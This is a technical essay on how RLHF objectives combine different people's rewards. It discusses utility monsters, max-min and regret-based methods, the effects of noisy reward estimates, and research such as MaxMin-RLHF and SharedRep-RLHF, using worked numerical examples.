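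The drawback is a form of absolute priority. For any benefit to any person, there is some better-off person whose gains could not outweigh it, however large. Stroppa admits this is counterintuitive but argues that prioritarians already accept something close to it. If they would always give up some welfare to help someone sufficiently worse off, repeating the trade commits them to giving up a thousand or a million times as much when the gap between the two people is wide enough.

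With power means, this drawback appears once p falls below 0. Every p below 1 has the weaker implication, but only a negative p limits how much one person can contribute to the objective. At p = −1, the objective is equivalent to maximizing Σ −1/u_i. Raising one person from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and no finite gain to someone already at 2 can match it, so the first person's gain takes absolute priority over any gain to someone only twice as well off. Negative p also gives extra influence to people with low conversion rates, like Bob, so it replaces one kind of outsized influence with another.

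### Whether the comparison means anything

Some people reject the thought experiment because it compares utilities between people. In the standard theory of rational choice, a utility function only represents one person's preferences and, like rewards fitted to choices, has no fixed zero or unit. If utility means only this, then "she gains 100 times as much as he does" is meaningless, and so is the idea of a utility monster.

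This warning against reading rewards as amounts of happiness is sound, but the training objective can still have a utility monster. A sum of rewards needs a unit for each person, and that unit will come from someone's choice or from an accident of how the reward models were fitted. If one person's unit makes their rewards 100 times larger, the policy at p = 1 will cater to them even if comparing rewards between people is meaningless.

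### What a monster would be in training data

In a set of recorded comparisons, a utility monster would be a stakeholder whose fitted reward gaps are far larger than everyone else's. Strong feelings could produce such gaps, but so could very consistent choices by a careful annotator with mild opinions. Suppose an annotator compares the same two answers 20 times and picks A every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5 gives that record an 87% probability and a gap of 10 gives it 99.9%. A larger gap always fits better, so there is no best finite value, and the fitted gap depends on when training stops or on any penalty the developers impose on large rewards.

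Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that choice frequencies misstate how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the two choice frequencies are almost identical, Bradley–Terry treats the improvements as about equally important.

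They also prove that no training method can always find the best model from such choices alone. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer on one. Two evaluators agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their recorded choices are the same, so a method that uses only those choices must pick the wrong model for one of them.

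As an alternative, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. The labelers reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. In one experiment, labelers also said which they preferred overall of two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a policy on choices without a separate reward model. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payment-based method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

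Training a full chatbot on the real judgments produced smaller gains. Both methods produced the preferred answer in about 51–52% of test cases. Weighting the cases by willingness to pay raised the payment-based method's score to 56.7% and DPO's to 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. We would expect this pattern if the payments direct training towards improvements that people consider important.

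The study is good evidence that choice frequencies are a poor measure of importance, but it can't show whether anyone is a utility monster. Whitfill and Slocum treat the labels as evidence about a single set of preferences, the developer's, and explicitly set aside how to combine different people's preferences. They also divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation, which removes any overall difference in intensity between labelers. Without that step, the amounts would partly reflect wealth, since five dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one. The payments were also hypothetical, so labelers could name a large sum without having to pay it.

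### Bending rewards before adding them

A developer can keep the sum but reduce the effect of very high rewards. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, do this with a formula inspired by the Inada conditions. These are assumptions in economics under which the first units of a good are extremely valuable and later units are worth less and less. For a reward r and a threshold t for an acceptable answer, the transformed reward is

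- ((r − t + 1)^p − 1) / p if r is above t, or log(r − t + 1) at p = 0;
- b × (r − t) if r is at or below t.

The paper writes the exponent as 1 − γ, which is p here. The curve flattens above the threshold. Below it, the curve is a straight line with slope b, so the formula can handle negative rewards and never gives unlimited weight to a very low one.

They tested the method on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. These are two qualities of an answer, so the experiment did not combine different people's rewards. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, using p = 0, b = 2 and t = 0, and compared the result with a plain sum. Excluding ties, a larger model acting as judge preferred the new model's answers in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons.

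The bend above the threshold, the part of the formula that would restrain a utility monster, had only a modest effect. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed it, the harmlessness win rate fell to 65% and the helpfulness win rate rose to 60%. Removing the steeper slope below the threshold did far more damage. The helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model often avoided answering.

With the same settings, the intense stakeholder among the 100 gets 99% of the behaviour, although Nash welfare, which also adds up logarithms, gives them 1%. The difference comes from the 1 inside the logarithm. Each ordinary person's reward is at most about 0.01 when they share the behaviour equally, and log(1 + r) is almost a straight line in that range, so it applies almost no diminishing returns to their rewards. Multiplying everyone's rewards by 100 reduces the intense stakeholder's share to 2%. This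 kind of transformation can restrain a utility monster only if the threshold and the unit suit the range where most people's rewards lie.

### When the intensity is real

All of these remedies lower the total benefit if the intense stakeholder really does benefit 100 times as much. In the example, Nash welfare produces a total reward of about 2, when 100 was possible. Moving 1% of the behaviour from an ordinary person to the intense one would take 0.01 from the first and give 1 to the second. For someone asking about a drug dose, a correct answer may matter thousands of times more than a pleasant tone does to someone else, and a rule that gives the two equal influence wastes most of the good the model could do.

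The utilitarian case for serving the intense stakeholder depends only weakly on the recorded rate being right. Suppose their true rate is either 100 or, if they are merely a consistent labeler with weak preferences, 0.1. Serving them all the time is then worth either 100 or 0.1, while serving anyone else is worth 1. Serving them has the higher expected reward as long as the chance that the intensity is real is above about 0.9%. A developer who maximizes the expected sum could therefore give this person everything while believing that the measurement is almost certainly wrong.

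Extreme rewards can therefore dominate a plain sum even when the evidence for them is very weak, which also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range would prevent this, but it would treat the person who needs the correct dose as having no more at stake than the person who dislikes the tone.

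## Hard-to-satisfy stakeholders when the worst-off come first

Lowering p protects a training objective from extreme rewards, but researchers usually choose a low p because an average can be high even when a minority fares badly.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit then gives A a reward about 0.4 higher. If the reference model wrote both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives A about 58 times as often as B, or about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It traces the problem to the penalty for leaving the reference model, which both keeps the policy close to that model and maintains variety in its answers. It proposes a separate setting for each function, so a developer could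 restore some variety without changing how the objective combines rewards.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, changed the objective itself and brought max-min into RLHF for language models. Their argument starts from pooled data. The best single fit reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how many labels each group supplies. They prove that this fit must differ from a group's own reward model by at least an amount proportional to

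ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the labels and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore fare worst. A further bound extends this to the trained policy. It concerns the "alignment gap", which is the reward a group would get from the best policy for it alone minus the reward it gets from the shared policy.

The method first sorts annotators into groups, unless the developer already knows the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats the last two steps. Then, in each round of training, it calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest average, minus the usual penalty.

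In a small experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority of 80% who wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% who wanted short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, the pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices correctly 72% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained on this reward model beat the original model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% of those judged by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the policy won 57.5% by the majority's preferences and 60% by the minority's.

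The majority therefore lost nothing in these tests. But in the film-review experiment, the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about tone. Because one review could please both groups, the experiment could hardly have shown a loss.

The argument for MaxMin-RLHF also doesn't quite match its training procedure, because the theorem is about the alignment gap and the procedure compares reward levels. A group that would be unhappy under any policy has a low reward but a small gap. MaxMin-RLHF gives that group priority even though pooling has lowered its reward only a little.

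*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the two groups close to parity. A smaller group supplies too few labels to train an accurate reward model of its own. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a common set of traits from everyone's labels, then learns only how much each group weights those traits. This improved win rates by up to 20%.

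Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy is most spread out across answers. Its reward is nearly the same for every answer, either because the group cares little which answer it gets or because its labels are noisy. Max-min training may therefore prioritize the group with the least at stake.

### What one person can cost the others

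Suppose that 100 stakeholders divide one unit of behaviour. Carol has a conversion rate of 0.01 and the other 99 have a rate of 1. The share formula gives:

| p | Carol's share | Carol's reward | Reward of each other person | Others' total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 9% | 0.0009 | 0.0092 | 0.91 |
| −3 | 24% | 0.0024 | 0.0077 | 0.76 |
| Max-min limit | 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |

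Moving from equal shares to the max-min split raises Carol's reward by about 0.005 and cuts the others' total from 0.99 to about 0.50. They lose 100 units of reward for every unit she gains.

The table assumes that the other 99 all want different things. If they all want the same answer, Carol's share is still 1% at p = 0, but it rises to 50% at p = −1, 91% at p = −3 and 99% under max-min. Under max-min, everyone has a reward of about 0.01, although the 99 could have had 1 each without her. A hard-to-satisfy person does the most damage when everyone else agrees, unlike a utility monster, who has the most influence when everyone else is divided. Increasing Carol's share lowers the rewards of all 99 at once, and they remain better off than she is until she has almost all of the behaviour.

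A good compromise doesn't necessarily help either. If the model could write the 85% compromise answer from Ann and Bob's case, writing it every time would give Carol 0.0085 and the others 0.85 each. The max-min policy instead writes for Carol alone about 99% of the time, which raises her reward to just under 0.01 and cuts everyone else's to the same level.

### Arrow's objection to Rawls

Economists raised this problem in response to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are allowed only if they improve the position of the worst off. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, pointed out that under this rule any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to a better-off person who stays above that level. In his example, max-min would apparently require medical procedures that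 keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty.

Rawls replied that such cases will not occur in practice, because he thought people's prospects in a society are so closely tied that improving those of the better-off also improves those of the worst-off. Arrow found this plainly false, since a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. He added that if Rawls were right, maximizing the minimum and maximizing the sum would lead to the same policies. In training, gains for others can easily fail to help the worst-off. Carol, for example, gets nothing from any answer written for someone else.

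Rawls also meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for deciding each allocation. Gibson develops a similar view of healthcare, in which a Rawlsian asks whether the procedure for allocating treatment is fair instead of setting the distribution directly. A training objective is partly like an institution, since one rule governs millions of conversations. But the optimizer applies that rule to every small trade-off, which is the use Rawls wanted to avoid.

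The most important reply is that Rawls measured people's positions by primary goods, not welfare. Primary goods are things people need whatever their aims, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. On this measure, someone who gets little satisfaction from a fair share of goods isn't badly off and has no claim to more. If we treat shares of the model's behaviour as the goods, max-min gives Carol and everyone else 1% each. This removes the problem, but it gives nothing extra to someone whose low conversion rate comes from a disability.

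Rawls derived his principles from what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that people in that position should maximize expected utility, and that max-min would lead them to absurd decisions. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 stakeholders would expect a reward of 0.0099 from equal shares and 0.0050 from the max-min split.

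Rawls favored greater caution because he thought that the probabilities were ill-defined and that a choice affecting a whole life justifies strong aversion to risk. Neither reason fits an ordinary chatbot well, because its developer can estimate how many users belong to each group and one poor answer rarely ruins a life.

### Three people with low rewards

A developer cannot tell from a person's low reward how hard that person is to satisfy. The developer could learn more by training a trial policy for that person alone. Under such a policy, Carol's reward would rise only slightly, to 0.01.

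Eve's conversion rate is 1, like everyone else's, but she wants the opposite of what the other 99 agree on. Her share would rise from 1% at p = 0 to 9% at p = −1, 24% at p = −3 and 50% under max-min, almost the same as Carol's in the table. Under max-min, Eve gains 0.5 and the other 99 together lose 49.5, but their loss is that large only because there are so many of them. She gains as much from each answer as any one of them loses. A compromise works much better here, since an answer worth 85% to everyone would raise the minimum from 0.5 to 0.85. Eve is the kind of outvoted minority that MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect.

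Dan's reward would not move, because no policy can please him. If it stays at 0.1 and there are two other people, a policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.8 has the same minimum as one that gives them 0.2 each. The max-min objective gives the same score to every policy that keeps the other two at or above 0.1. If training also penalizes moving away from the reference model, the reference model itself scores highest, as long as it gives nobody less than 0.1. A single person whom nothing can please can therefore prevent training from benefiting anyone else.

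If Dan's reward is positive, his part of the sum is a constant for any finite p and doesn't change which of these policies is better. If his reward is exactly zero, M_p is zero for every policy whenever p ≤ 0. A positive but stuck reward still matters once there is a penalty. At p = −5, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, a small gain for one of the other two raises M_p by only 1.8% of that gain, compared with 33% at p = 1, so the penalty is about 18 times as strong relative to the benefit of helping them.

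### Leximin

When the lowest reward can't be raised, the usual fix is leximin. It compares two policies by their lowest rewards and, if those are equal, by their second-lowest, then their third-lowest, and so on. In Dan's case, both policies have a lowest reward of 0.1, but their second-lowest rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so leximin picks the policy with 0.8, which is better for the other two.

Leximin doesn't solve the problem with Carol, because her reward can rise a little and so she keeps absolute priority. Even for Dan, it works only if the tie is exact. Fitted rewards contain small errors, and if Dan's came out at 0.1001 under the worse policy, leximin would choose that policy.

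A developer could treat nearly equal rewards as ties, but this can make the comparisons circular. Suppose differences of up to 0.01 count as ties, and three policies give two people these rewards:

| Policy | Lowest reward | Second-lowest reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.108 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.116 | 0.3 |

Policy A beats policy B on the second-lowest reward, and B beats policy C on the second-lowest reward too. But C beats A on the lowest reward, so none of the three is best.

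### Spending scarce labels on the people whom the data represent worst

Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (October 2026), the method by which Ding and colleagues decide whose feedback to buy, gives some evidence of what a low p does in practice. An AI model first predicts which of two answers each person would choose. Person i's score, U_i, is 1 minus the average squared error of these predictions, and buying a true label removes the error on that comparison. The method repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated gain in

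Σ w_i (U_i + 0.5)^p / p,

where w_i is a fixed weight for each person.

The score measures how accurately the training labels record someone's preferences, not how satisfied that person is with the model, so a person could have a perfect score and dislike every answer. The experiment also includes no one like Dan, because buying labels can always correct a person's record.

The experiments used synthetic profiles of people from four regions and obtained labels for 20% of the comparisons. One setting used p = 1 and equal weights, and the other used p = −5 and doubled the weights of a randomly chosen tenth of the people. Compared with the first setting, the second raised the average score of the people with doubled weights by about 4 percentage points and lowered the overall average by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The lowest-scoring tenth did worse in three of the four regions, although a low p is supposed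 to help them.

Changing one setting at a time shows that the weights caused the loss. With equal weights, lowering p from 1 to −5 raised the lowest tenth's score by 0.08 to 0.29 points. With p at 1, doubling the favoured group's weights raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points and directed over a third of the budget to it, but lowered both the overall average and the lowest tenth's score. Keeping the doubled weights and lowering p to −5 then raised the lowest tenth's score by 1.2 to 1.5 points and the average by 0.4 to 0.6, but lowered the favoured group's score.

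The effect of p was small because the scores were close together and the added 0.5 brought their ratios even closer to 1. In the Africa data, the average person started at 0.819 and the lowest tenth at 0.771. At p = −5, a gain for someone at the lower score counts only 1.25 times as much as the same gain for someone at the average, less than the doubling the favoured group received. The choice of setting mattered even less after training. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of weights and p, none of their accuracy measures for people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points.

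They also prove that fixed weights stop mattering when p is low enough. If exactly one way of spending the budget maximizes the lowest score, then below some value of p that way also maximizes the objective, for any positive weights. This is because a weight only multiplies a person's term by a constant, while lowering p makes the ratio between a lower-scoring person's term and a higher-scoring person's grow without limit.

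The required p can be extreme. With 100 equally weighted people, a best possible minimum of 0.80 and a next-best minimum of 0.79, their formula guarantees the result only below about p = −596. This is consistent with the strong effect weights had at p = −5.

The theorem means that a developer moving towards max-min can't rely on weights to limit the influence of hard-to-satisfy people. Cutting Carol's weight to a hundredth of everyone else's reduces her share from 1% to 0.01% at p = 0, but only from 32% to 18% at p = −5, and it has no effect under max-min.

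### Which groups models match worst

Whether these problems arise in practice depends partly on whether the same groups are always worst off. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* using OpinionQA, a 2023 dataset that pairs Americans' answers to opinion surveys with those of language models. For each demographic group, they found the weighted mix of models that best matched the group's answers.

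People who described themselves as very conservative were consistently the hardest ideological group to match. Protestants were the hardest religious group to match in a 2017 survey on gender and health, while agnostics were the hardest in a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy. The highest earners were the hardest income group to match in 2021. A max-min objective might therefore favour different groups depending on which questions the developer chose.

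Errors for the hardest groups were moderately higher than average, by 5–20%. If a group's reward is 1 minus its error and the average error is 0.10, a group with a 20% larger error would have a reward of 0.88, against 0.90 for the average group. At p = −5, its gains would count only 1.14 times as much as the average group's, but under max-min it would still come before everyone else.

This evidence is about models from 2023 or earlier and shows which groups they failed to match. It doesn't show that those groups are hard to please, since very conservative people, for example, might be quite satisfied with a model trained for them.

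Asking a model to answer as a member of a group does not reliably close such gaps. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that earlier studies narrowed them this way but could not eliminate them. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the shift was not reliably towards the new group's real opinions. Simulated answers were least trustworthy for racial groups. If a developer used such answers to fill in missing labels, a racial group could have the lowest recorded reward because the simulation was poor. A max-min objective would then train the model to fit the simulated preferences.

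## When a low reward is a measurement error

Max-min training gives priority to whoever has the lowest recorded reward. Each recorded reward is an estimate, and the lowest of many estimates is usually below the true value.

Suppose ten people all have a true reward of 0.5, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Each person's estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the ten is 1.54σ too low on average, because it is the one with the most negative error. With a hundred people, the figure is 2.51σ. If σ is 0.05, the lowest of the hundred estimates will average about 0.37.

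The max-min objective treats that person as the worst-off. A policy that gave them 0.01 more and took 0.005 from each of the other 99 would usually count as an improvement. The others would lose about half a unit in total to help someone no worse off than they were.

The lowest estimate also tends to come from the people whose estimates are noisiest. If ten of the hundred have an error of 0.1 and the other 90 have an error of 0.02, the lowest estimate belongs to one of the ten about 97% of the time. The highest estimate belongs to one of them just as often, but max-min uses only the lowest.

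### How noise raises a person's weight at milder p

Error has a similar effect at any p below 1. A small gain for someone with reward u has weight u^(p−1), and this weight rises more when u is underestimated than it falls when u is overestimated by the same amount. If the recorded reward is u + e, the weight is approximately

u^(p−1) × [1 + (p−1)(e/u) + ((p−1)(p−2)/2)(e/u)²].

If the errors average zero and have standard deviation σ, the middle term disappears on average and e² becomes σ². Noise therefore raises the average weight by a fraction of about

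(1−p)(2−p)/2 × (σ/u)².

With a 10% error, there is no increase at p = 1, and the increase is 1% at p = 0, 3% at p = −1 and 21% at p = −5.

To check the last figure, suppose the estimate is 10% too low half the time and 10% too high the other half. At p = −5, the weight is 1.88 times the correct one in the first case and 0.56 times in the second, an average of 1.22. The approximation gets worse as errors grow. With errors of 30%, it gives an average of 2.9 times the correct weight, but the exact average is 4.4. These figures are averages over many people, but one person whose reward is recorded 10% too low keeps 1.88 times the correct weight until somebody corrects the estimate.

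The formula applies to errors that shift a person's reward without changing how much they appear to gain from each improvement. An error that multiplies all of someone's rewards by c also multiplies their apparent gains by c, so it multiplies their influence by c^p. The average increase in influence is then p(p−1)/2 × (σ/u)². With a 10% error, this is zero at p = 0, 1% at p = −1 and 15% at p = −5.

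Economists have made similar calculations for incomes. Chesher and Schluter (2002), in *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error*, derived the approximate effect of measurement error on a range of inequality and poverty measures. They found that this effect depends on the variance of the errors but not on the shape of their distribution. Anyone with an estimate of that variance can therefore correct the measure, as Chesher and Schluter did with Indonesian household spending data. If the error is small and its size is known, a developer could likewise divide a noisy person's weight by 1 plus the fraction above.

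### Too few labels, erratic labels and a poor fit

Apart from deliberate understatement, a recorded reward can be wrong because the person gave too few labels or labelled erratically, or because the reward model fits their preferences poorly.

With too few labels, the estimate may be too high or too low, and low p gives extra influence to those whose estimates happen to be too low. The problem is worst near zero. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a group whose reward is 1 with a small probability q and otherwise 0. If another group always gets 1, Nash welfare is √q. At q = 0.01 the true welfare is 0.1, but there is a 37% chance that 100 observations of the first group are all zero, which makes the estimated welfare zero. If the groups can have unequal weights, no fixed number of observations is enough for every case. Power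 means of losses, by contrast, are essentially no harder to estimate than the losses themselves. Cousins's *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* derives bounds on the error in such estimates when each group supplies a finite sample.

Erratic labelling predictably shrinks the fitted gaps between answers. As in Bob's case, it increases a person's influence only when p is below 0. More labels of the same quality do not correct this and only make the developer more confident in the shrunken gaps.

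A reward model fits a group poorly when it cannot represent what the group cares about. Suppose a group judges medical answers by whether they respect a religious rule, but nothing in the model's inputs tracks that rule. The group's choices then look partly random, and the fitted gaps shrink much as they do with erratic labels. But giving the group extra weight does it little good, because training optimizes an inaccurate estimate of what the group wants, and everyone else gives something up for a change that may not help the group at all. More labels help only if the developer also improves the model.

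### Subtracting each group's own best loss

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) appears to be the first paper to describe the problem clearly for worst-group training. Worst-group training minimizes the highest group loss, so it is the counterpart of max-min for prediction errors.

In their example, a model has to use one number to predict outcomes in two groups. Outcomes in the steady group are always 0.1. In the noisy group they are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5. The model can predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that either prediction would give it.

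| Prediction | Steady group's loss | Noisy group's loss | Steady group's regret | Noisy group's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Minimizing the worst loss selects 0.6, where the worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 at 0.3. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 but raises the steady group's by 0.21. Minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3, where no group's regret exceeds 0.03.

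The subtraction works because randomness in the noisy group's outcomes adds 0.25 to its loss whatever the model predicts. The group's best attainable loss includes the same 0.25, so the two cancel. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds generally for squared error, because a group's loss equals the squared distance between the predictions and the group's true averages, plus the variance of its outcomes. Minimizing the worst regret therefore minimizes the largest gap between a group's squared distance and the smallest the model could achieve for that group.

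Agarwal and Zhang's method requires a separate best model for every group, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hastings and colleagues avoid much of this computation by training an adversary to look for systematic patterns in the model's errors. Pure noise has no such pattern, so it does not give a group extra priority. Their method ran faster than minimax regret and performed about as well on synthetic data and a dataset of celebrity photographs.

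Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, extended the idea to data from many known groups and applied it to kidney-transplant records from hundreds of centres. They warn that if one group has a much larger unavoidable loss than the others, worst-group training may optimize for that group alone. They also give conditions under which low worst-case regret on the observed groups extends to similar groups missing from the data.

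### What regret does with Carol and the utility monster

Regret, applied to rewards, is the alignment gap from the theory behind MaxMin-RLHF. Minimax regret minimizes the largest such gap. Carol's conversion rate is 0.01, so her reward can never be more than 0.01 below its maximum. If the other 99 people all want the same answer, she gets about 99% of the behaviour under max-min but only 1% under minimax regret.

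But minimax regret favours a utility monster, someone whose rewards are on a much larger scale than everyone else's. Suppose one stakeholder wants one behaviour and 99 others all want another, and the first stakeholder's reward rises 100 times as fast as theirs as the preferred behaviour becomes more common. That stakeholder gets 1% of the behaviour under max-min and 99% under minimax regret. Subtracting a person's best reward removes any constant added to their rewards but doesn't change the scale, so someone with inflated rewards appears to have a larger regret.

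Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a case where minimizing the worst loss is arguably better. Suppose there are three models, and model A gives one group no loss and a second group a loss of 1. Model B gives them losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and model C gives them 0.501 and 0.4. Minimax regret selects B, because its worst regret is 0.5 and C's is 0.501. Compared with C, B raises the second group's loss by 0.5 and lowers the first group's by only 0.001.

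Overfitting can distort regret for small groups. A flexible model can almost memorize a small group's few labels, which makes the group's best attainable loss look too low and its regret too high. Regret therefore handles noisy groups well when there is plenty of data, but it can still give a small group too much priority when data is scarce.

Another option is to use the ratio between each group's welfare and the best welfare it could have, which cancels the unit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, bound the worst case of this ratio for every group in a list at once, using one comparison per user. The number of users required grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so a group making up 1% of users requires ten times as much data as one making up 10%. In tests with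 human coffee ratings and ratings written by language models, the ratio improved for every group. However, their policy uses each user's group memberships, so it avoids some of the conflicts that arise when all users get the same behaviour.

### Finding the worst-off group

Max-min training needs enough data to identify the group with the lowest reward, as well as to predict what each group likes. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated how many extra labels are enough to identify that group. The number grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the difference in how widely the ideal policies of the worst-off group and the next worst-off group spread across answers. Halving Δ multiplies the number by about 16, while halving the acceptable error in ordinary RLHF multiplies the number of labels by four. Confusing two groups with almost equal rewards barely changes the current minimum, but it changes whose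 preferences the policy learns next.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared SharedRep-RLHF, which learns common traits from everyone's labels, with MaxMin-RLHF on three tasks: film reviews, school maths problems and conversations with a single reply. They used scoring formulas to simulate preferences for the first two. In film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about a positive tone and somewhat about length. In maths, the majority wanted brief solutions, the minority wanted detailed reasoning, and both also valued correct answers. For these two tasks, the table gives the minority's average score and, in brackets, how often the minority preferred the policy to one trained on the true rewards.

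| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 (21%) | 0.687 (25%) | 0.239 (20%) | 0.310 (30%) |
| 5% | 0.628 (25%) | 0.690 (26%) | 0.137 (5%) | 0.288 (25%) |
| 10% | 0.647 (28%) | 0.706 (32%) | 0.194 (11%) | 0.293 (29%) |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 (31%) | 0.277 (25%) |
| 20% | 0.673 (24%) | 0.725 (31%) | 0.296 (32%) | 0.270 (23%) |

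The policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so measurement error lowered the minority's scores considerably under both methods. SharedRep-RLHF did better on reviews at every minority share and on maths at shares up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on maths at 15% and 20%. One would expect such a crossover, because shared traits describe any particular group imperfectly and a group with enough labels may do better with its own model. But the maths scores don't rise steadily as the minority grows, so something besides the number of labels must also affect them.

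### When caution adds to the weight

Developers often deal with uncertain rewards by lowering them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe the usual methods. A developer trains several reward models and uses either their lowest prediction or their average minus a multiple of their variance. This discourages the policy from giving answers that score well only because a reward model is wrong. Hahami and colleagues derive both methods from one formula for the adjusted reward,

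−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the plausible values of r. If these values are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the result is μ − σ²/(2β).

This penalty is sensible for a single stakeholder, but combined with a low p it increases the influence of whoever has the least data. Suppose two people have an average estimated reward of 0.5. One has supplied many labels, so σ is 0.05, and the other few, so σ is 0.2. At β = 0.1, their adjusted rewards are 0.4875 and 0.30. A small gain for the person with few labels then counts 1.6 times as much as the same gain for the other at p = 0, 2.6 times at p = −1 and 18 times at p = −5. At p = 1 the weights stay equal, so the penalty affects the policy only if it is larger for some answers than for others.

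When α = −1/β, Hahami and colleagues' formula is the same as the exponential welfare formula APPA uses. APPA averages over different groups' rewards, while Hahami and colleagues average over different guesses about one person's reward. A developer who uses both caution and a low p penalizes both inequality between people and variation between guesses, and the combination gives extra weight to anyone the developer has little data on.

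The person may not benefit much from this weight. If the penalty varies between answers, the policy can raise the person's adjusted reward by choosing answers whose reward is well known over answers the person would like more. The penalty is also hard to measure. A standard reward model gives no estimate of its own uncertainty, and Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models the estimated variance typically has an error of about 71%. People's weights can therefore differ just because their penalties do.

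Zhong and colleagues build this kind of caution into Nash welfare. They calculate each policy's Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, then choose the policy that scores highest. They prove that the chosen policy's true Nash welfare is close to the best possible. But the guarantee covers only total welfare and doesn't limit how much uncertainty shifts influence between people. They also assume that every party provides the same number of labels, which hides this problem.

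If each group's penalty depends on its own labels and 100 of 10,000 labels come from the minority, the minority's penalty is about ten times the majority's. SharedRep-RLHF instead calculates one penalty from the whole dataset and subtracts it from every group's reward. The same group stays lowest, so the penalty does not change which group has priority under max-min. However, a pooled penalty may understate the uncertainty about a small group that has little in common with the rest.

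### Reducing the error

Collecting more labels is the most direct remedy for too little data. Quadrupling a person's labels roughly halves their error, which cuts the 21% inflation at p = −5 to about 5%. Who provides the extra labels also matters. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a fixed number of equally costly observations between groups, based on each group's welfare weight, how noisy its outcomes are and how relevant its measured characteristics are to the objective. Ding and colleagues' method buys labels for people whom AI predictions represent badly. It recovered 75–86% of the average benefit of using true labels throughout while buying only a fifth of them.

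Buying labels mainly for people with low recorded rewards would tend to correct rewards that are too low but miss those that are too high, because people with overestimated rewards appear satisfied and get no new labels. Part of the labeling budget should therefore depend only on how uncertain each person's reward is.

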